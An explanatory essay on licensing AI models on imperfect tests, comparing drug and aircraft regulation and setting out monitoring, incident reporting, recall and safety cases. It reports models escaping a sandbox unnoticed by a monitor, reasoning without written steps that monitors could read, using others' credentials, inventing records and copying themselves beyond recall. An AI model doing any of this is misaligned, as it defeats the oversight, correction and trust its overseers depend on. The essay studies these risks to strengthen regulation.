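Other industries also license products on imperfect tests. A drug trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Regulators approve the drug anyway, collect reports from doctors and withdraw it if necessary. Aviation authorities certified the Boeing 737 MAX and grounded it in 2019 after two crashes. These cases are the best reply to sceptics because they show that an inconclusive test can still be useful if someone monitors the product afterwards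 and can withdraw it.

Parts of such a system already exist for AI:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before approval | Company tests, voluntary government tests in the US and UK, and China's content tests | Agreed pass marks for catastrophic risks |
| Monitoring in use | Companies use AI to check their agents' actions and written reasoning | Regular outside checks of the results, and monitors that a capable model cannot evade |
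| Incident reports | Duties in the EU and some US states | Clear coverage of internal models and near misses |
| Recall | Developers can switch off models that run on their own servers | A way to recall downloaded or stolen copies |
| Safety cases | OpenAI has introduced them | An independent authority that can reject them |

Monitoring needs the most improvement because models are getting better at evading it. AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Its safeguards were off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

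Written reasoning is also becoming less useful to monitors because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It suits AI better than a single score because it can combine tests, monitoring and containment. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. OpenAI could no longer make the first argument about hacking once it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for that risk. The other two arguments depend on monitoring and alignment tests, which provide weaker evidence.

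OpenAI wants adversarial audits to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents with a lot of compute search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have already found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. The method can find problems that a fixed test misses, but the developer writes the safety case and chooses what goes into it. An examiner should be able to run its own searches with at least as much compute.

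The comparison with drugs and aircraft is weakest for loss of control. Authorities could ground the 737 MAX because they knew where the planes were, but a regulator could not recall a model that had copied itself to unidentified computers. Any licence for a model that might do this should require good containment, however well the model scores on evaluations.

A temporary licence is defensible now for other risks, starting with hacking. It could last six months, cover particular tools, uses and numbers of copies, and require a new review after any major change. The authority could suspend the licence if the developer's monitoring stopped working, even before anyone was hurt.
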